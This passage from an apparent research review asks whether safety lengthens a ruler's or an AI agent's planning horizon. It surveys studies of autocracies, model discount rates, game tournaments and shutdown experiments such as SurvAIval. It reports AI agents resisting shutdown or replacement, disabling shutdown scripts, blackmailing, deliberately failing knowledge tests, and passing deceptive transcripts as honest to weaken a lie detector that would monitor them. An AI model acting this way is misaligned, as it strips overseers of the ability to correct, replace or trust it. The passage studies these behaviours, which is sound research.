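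Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu's *Making Autocracy Work* (2007) gives a different reason for doubt, finding that leaders changed more often in successful autocracies than in unsuccessful ones. In their account, autocracies do well when the group that keeps the leader in power is willing to remove him for poor performance and can stay in power without him. Such a leader has something to lose and can keep it by governing well. His situation resembles that of an agent under a conditional threat of shutdown, which works best when the agent has a valuable future. The finding is therefore compatible with the idea that security lengthens horizons, but it suggests that a long horizon is not enough to make a ruler govern well.

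Rulers can also make themselves safer by arranging who will succeed them. In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Monarchs were less likely to lose their thrones in states where the eldest son inherited. When the heir is clear, nobles have less reason to fear a succession struggle, and so less reason to desert the king early. The study supports step 2, since a succession rule can reduce a ruler's risk of losing the throne, but it does not test whether safer kings planned further ahead.

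Some things rulers do to stay in power make their countries poorer. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, 2006) models a ruler who may block new technology because the changes it brings might help his rivals. Nineteenth-century Russia and Austria-Hungary, for example, held back railways and factories partly out of fear of unrest. In the model, a ruler with strong competitors allows change because he would probably lose power if he fell behind. A firmly entrenched ruler also allows it, because it is unlikely to bring him down. Rulers in between block it, because they have power worth keeping and a real chance of losing it. As such a ruler becomes fully secure, he has more to lose, but the risk of losing it falls, and in this model he does less to protect himself.

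## Experiments with AI systems

Researchers can run the same AI system hundreds of times, tell it its exact chance of survival, and change only that figure between runs, which they could never do with people or rulers. So far they have mostly studied the steps of the feedback argument separately, usually in large language models. Some have measured how patient the systems are, some have varied the chance that a game will end, and others have observed what systems do when people want to shut them down.

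### Stated patience

According to step 3, a system that becomes safer will give later results more weight. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much weight several models already give them. It used a questionnaire designed for people, with 27 choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum after a delay. The answers give k, the daily discount rate in the hyperbolic formula 1/(1 + kt).

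| Who answered | k per day | Value today of $100 due in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | $63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $52 |
| People in a comparison group | 0.013 | $17 |
| People addicted to heroin | 0.025 | $10 |

By this measure the models are far more patient than people. This matters to the loop because a system's time preference limits how long its horizon can become. But even the most patient models discounted the money by 37% over the first year, compared with 1% in most of the examples above. The questionnaire also doesn't test step 3, which is about how patience changes as danger changes. The models faced no threat while they answered, and they had no use for the money.

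It isn't clear that the models have a stable discount rate. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also varied the later sum in each question to find the point at which a model would change its answer. For Qwen3-4B, these points implied an average k of 0.076, about thirty times the figure from the questionnaire. Qwen3-8B had such a point in only 8 of the 27 questions. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, it chose $31 today over a guaranteed $620 in a week.

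In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found a different oddity in the same family of models. Qwen3-4B required less extra money to accept a longer delay than a shorter one, the reverse of ordinary discounting. The larger Qwen3-8B required more for a longer delay, as a person would, though it hardly discounted over short delays.

The loop also requires a system to consider how much time it has. In another test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When they set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. One small model still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because it picked whichever option was presented first. The strongest models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the smaller sum at least 95% of the time, so failures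 in small models are a poor guide to what more capable systems can do.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing step 3. The researchers gave 12 models similar choices under different instructions. Only two, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, became much more patient when told to be future-oriented rather than present-oriented. Some others, including GPT-4o, became less patient. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini became less patient when the instructions described a national disaster with scarce resources and an uncertain future.

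This may not be a case of danger shortening a horizon, although it looks that way. The same instructions told the models to forget that they were AI and answer as human beings, so they may have imitated how people behave in a crisis. Scarcity is also a reason to want money now, whatever the chance of dying, and the disaster posed no threat to the models themselves.

A model's patience can also change without any change in the danger it faces. Rios-Sialer and colleagues identified parts of a small Qwen3 model that influence its choices between earlier and later results. They added a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity, which multiplied the odds of it favouring a long-term option by about 3.4. If developers could reliably set a system's patience this way, they could break step 3 directly. The method is still far from reliable, since the evidence comes from one small model and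 the quality of its writing declined when the researchers strengthened the pattern.

### Games that may end after any round

A direct test of step 1 is to tell a system how likely its game is to end and see whether it gives the later rounds less weight. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) did this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0.

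Defecting always scores more in the current round, so the only selfish reason to cooperate is to protect later rounds. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for the rest of the match. If the match ends after each round with probability p, a player who always cooperates can expect 3/p points. One who always defects can expect

5 + (1 − p)/p.

Cooperation earns more than defection if p, the chance that the game ends after each round, is below 50%. The expected total for cooperation is 30 points against 14 for defection when p is 10%, 12 against 8 when p is 25%, and 4 against 5.3 when p is 75%. The opponent's retaliation works like a conditional threat of shutdown, which deters the player less when few further rounds are likely.

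Payne and Alloui-Cros entered language models in tournaments against ten fixed strategies from earlier research. Each tournament had 24 players at a time, and after each of five phases, the more successful types received more places in the next. Before every move, the models were told the chance that the match would end after that round. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

| Model | 10% chance of ending | 25% chance of ending | 75% chance of ending |
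|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |

Both Gemini models cooperated less as the future became less certain, as step 1 predicts. GPT-4o mini cooperated more when the chance of the game ending was 75%. It kept cooperating with players that exploited it and was gone from the tournament by the third phase. A fifth model, Claude 3 Haiku, cooperated 96% of the time, but it played only at a 10% chance of ending.

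The models' written reasons help explain the difference. In a sample from the 75% tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned how long the match might last in 99% of cases. In the 25% tournament, it cooperated 62% of the time when it mentioned this and 82% of the time when it didn't. GPT-4o mini mentioned it less often as the danger rose, although the sample at 75% contained only ten of its decisions. Gemini's reasons and choices changed together, though a written reason doesn't prove what caused a choice.

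Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, and the mix of opponents changed from phase to phase, so the smaller differences may mean little. The gap between 2% and 96% is much harder to attribute to chance. All five models are now several generations old. The results show that a language model can treat a risk of ending as a reason to discount the future, and that a similar model may not.

They apply only to the end of a match, after which the same program went on to play others. The models also had no way to prolong a match, so the tournaments couldn't test whether the models would work to protect a longer future.

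### Agents that can run out of money

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose choices affect how long they last. Each agent has a budget that grows with its rewards and shrinks with its losses, and the agent has to stop if the budget reaches zero. Researchers call this setup a survival bandit, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

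Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved how an agent that maximizes its total reward over a fixed number of rounds will behave, given certain conditions on the rewards and risks.

- If it has a small budget and many rounds left, it chooses the action most likely to keep it going, even if another pays more on average. This is a version of step 4.
- If it has a small budget and few rounds left, it gambles. It looks for the best possible gain and ignores how large the loss might be.
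- If its budget is large enough, it chooses whatever pays most on average and pays no attention to survival. Like the firmly entrenched ruler in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, it has a valuable future but little to fear.

The gambling occurs because an agent can't lose more than it has. Suppose an AI assistant has 10 points of goodwill with a user, who will leave if the total reaches zero, and there is time for one more answer. A moderate answer adds 10 points with a probability of 90% and otherwise loses 20. A very detailed answer adds 10 points with a probability of 95% and otherwise loses 100. The moderate answer is better for the user because it adds 7 points on average, compared with 4.5 for the detailed one. But the assistant can lose only its 10 points, so its own average gain is 8 points from the moderate answer and 9 from the detailed one, and it gives the detailed answer.

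Increasing the penalty from 100 to 1,000 wouldn't change the assistant's choice, because it would never bear the extra loss. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that a designer would instead have to reward an alternative that can't lead to the bad outcome. Using danger to keep a system short-sighted has this further drawback, because a system that expects to stop soon and has little to lose may take risks that fall mainly on other people.

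Another experiment tested five language models on a simple game. A player starts with $1 and chooses between two coins in each round. The silver coin always pays $1, while the golden coin is equally likely to win or lose $10. A player who runs out of money has to stop. With three rounds to play, the best plan that starts with the golden coin leaves an average of $6.88, and the best plan that starts with silver leaves $6.50. With ten rounds, starting with silver is better, with an average of $11 compared with $10, because a player who goes bankrupt in the first round would miss many more rounds.

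All five models chose the silver coin in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the three models that reason at length before answering (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the golden coin, but switched to silver when the researchers told them to keep their reasoning short. The other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose silver in this game too.

The reasoning models took the safe option only when there was a longer future to protect, which fits step 4. But silver also has the higher average payoff in a single round, so a model could choose it without thinking about survival. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present the test as an illustration rather than a statistical result. They also varied the number of rounds in the game, while the feedback argument requires the agent's own safety to lengthen its horizon.

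### When the decision concerns the agent

*SurvAIval* places agents in simulated workplaces where they make decisions about themselves, unlike a coin game, where bankruptcy doesn't affect whether a model keeps running. In each of its 142 scenarios, a simulated person asks an agent to make a decision, such as whether to accept shutdown, hand its work to a replacement or report its own fault. The agent uses software tools to find out what the decision would mean for it, and then to act.

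The researchers tested 15 models from six developers in a total of 6,944 episodes. They counted an episode as self-preservation if the agent tried to stop, delay or undo a decision to shut it down, replace it, restrict it or retrain it, regardless of its motive. This happened in 26% of episodes, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the self-preservation episodes, the person never got the outcome they needed.

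Some agents clearly took step 2 and reduced a danger to themselves. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and the deletion of their weights, and in 5% when the score had no consequences. When labelling transcripts to help train a lie detector, they passed off deceptive transcripts as honest in 21% of episodes if the detector would monitor the agents themselves, and in 7% if it would monitor another agent or a human employee.

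To find out what drives this behaviour, the researchers varied one condition at a time in 12 scenarios. The table shows the share of all episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome, and the share in which agents showed self-preservation and gave their own fate or their task as the main reason.

| Change to the scenario | Outcome blocked | Cited own fate | Cited the task |
|---|---|---|---|
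| None | 24% | 10% | 12% |
| The agent faces restriction instead of permanent deletion | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| The work will get done without the agent | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| A better successor is available | 19% | 9% | 9% |
| An outside reviewer receives the full log | 20% | 10% | 9% |
| The outcome happens unless the agent stops it | 16% | 19% | 9% |

Replacing deletion with restriction halved the blocked outcomes. A restricted agent keeps running and keeps its data, so it has less to lose. Agents cited their own fate in fewer cases, which fits the idea that an agent's motive to survive depends on how much it would lose by stopping. They cited the task in as many cases as before, presumably because a restricted agent might still be unable to finish its work.

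Arranging for the work to continue produced the opposite pattern, halving the cases in which agents cited the task and leaving the others unchanged. This matches the earlier distinction between a hazard to an agent and a hazard to its goal, since a reliable fallback protects the goal as a successor would.

The better successor and the outside reviewer made so little difference to the blocked outcomes that it could be due to chance. The reviewer result is weak evidence about whether threats deter AI systems, because a reviewer who reads a log won't necessarily punish anyone.

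Self-preservation was also more effective when the step required the agent's help. When agents had to carry out the step themselves, they blocked it in 82% of the cases of self-preservation, often by agreeing and then doing nothing. When the step was already scheduled, agents objected slightly more often but prevented it in fewer than half of these cases. Shutdown is therefore likely to be more credible if it doesn't require the system's cooperation.

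An agent's stated reason may not be its real one. For one model, gpt-oss-120b, the researchers could also read the reasoning it produced before replying. In that reasoning, the model mentioned its own survival in 4% of episodes when it faced restriction, compared with 45–67% under every other condition. In 35 of its 79 cases of self-preservation, it reasoned mainly about its own survival, but it told the person so in only 17 of those 35.

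Other results suggest that agents don't always protect themselves out of a wish to survive. A coding agent showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes when someone asked it to uninstall itself and delete its memory. The rate rose to 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In a scenario about cutting costs, agents protected an ordinary software tool at least as often as they protected themselves.

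Replacing deletion with restriction reduced blocked outcomes by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but hardly at all for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the person in 43% of its cases. The researchers counted this as delay because the person had asked the agent to decide, but they accept that deferring can be reasonable. Gemini 3.1 Pro often concealed what it was doing or intervened to stop the change.

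Some models may have behaved as they did because they recognised a test. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B called the episode a probable test in at least 95% of the reasoning that the researchers could read, but still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of those episodes. When the researchers told agents that they were in an evaluation, the rate of self-preservation fell only from 68% to 60%. By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Lynch and colleagues, which *SurvAIval* cites, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the cases where it said the situation was real and in 7% of those where it said it was being tested.

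### Unfinished tasks and threats of deletion

*SurvAIval* also summarises several earlier shutdown experiments, whose findings conflict on what causes resistance. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish tested agents that still had work to do when a script was going to shut them down, and some agents disabled the script. *SurvAIval* reports that stronger instructions to allow the shutdown reduced this sabotage in most models but did not eliminate it.

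Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda had examined an earlier version of the experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They argued that the models had received conflicting goals and ambiguous instructions about which came first. When they clarified the instructions, the resistance stopped completely. They concluded that the original result was weaker evidence than it seemed that models value survival as an end in itself. They thought resistance might still return in a modified setting or over a much larger number of trials.

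An agent that disables a shutdown script so that it can finish its work has the motive that Omohundro and Bostrom described, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. But if it stops doing so as soon as someone makes clear that shutdown takes priority, that motive is weaker than its tendency to follow instructions. Thorstad's objection applies because a request to stop can change what an agent does. Schlatter and colleagues' result suggests that clear instructions are enough to make some models allow shutdown, but not others.

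Experiments on the threat of permanent deletion have also had mixed results. The table lists the findings as *SurvAIval* reports them, along with its own findings.

| Experiment | Change to the threat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schlatter and colleagues | Told models that they would never run again | Slightly more sabotage of shutdown, in models that already showed it |
| Hopman and colleagues | Removed a threat of deletion | Almost no scheming left, for one model under one set of instructions |
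| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Told agents that permanent termination would follow | No clear effect on how often they took a shortcut that broke the rules |
| *SurvAIval* | Replaced deletion with restriction | Half as many blocked outcomes |

These experiments measured different behaviour in different models and settings, so their results don't necessarily contradict one another. The threat of deletion affected Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro very differently even within *SurvAIval*, where both faced the same scenarios. An experiment on only one of these models could have found a large effect or none, depending on which one it used.

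An agent can have more to lose when shutdown would be permanent, even if it looks no further ahead. These studies are therefore evidence about part of step 4, the link between what an agent stands to lose and how hard it resists. They don't show that being safer makes an agent care more about the distant future.

### Testing the feedback itself

None of these experiments changed a system's chance of survival and then measured how far ahead it planned. The tests of DReST-trained models measured whether the models would accept worse results in return for a later shutdown, but not whether they became more patient when their survival was more secure.

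A simple game could test both steps. The player earns one point per round, and the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round. The player can spend points to halve that chance permanently, as often as it likes. A player that wants the highest total score and has no time preference should spend up to 10 points on the first halving, 20 on the second and 40 on the third. A player that knew more halvings were coming might spend more on the first, as in the short-horizon trap, so researchers would need to offer them one at a time, without warning.

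Researchers could measure the player's horizon by offering it an investment that takes one point now and returns two points ten rounds later. If the game has a 10% chance of ending each round, the return is worth only 0.7 points on average, so the player should refuse. Once that chance is halved to 5%, the return is worth 1.2 points and the player should accept. Giving some players the halving for free would show whether patience depends on being safe or on having paid for safety.

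A capable language model might pass such a test by doing the arithmetic, as the reasoning models did in the coin game. That would show that it can follow the feedback argument on behalf of a player, but not that it applies the argument to itself. To test whether it does, researchers could use scenarios like those in *SurvAIval*. They could tell some agents that they were likely to be replaced within a month and others that they were unlikely to be, and let both groups choose between quick and slow projects. If the agents at lower risk of replacement chose more slow projects, researchers could then offer both groups a way to reduce that risk and compare how much they would give up for it.
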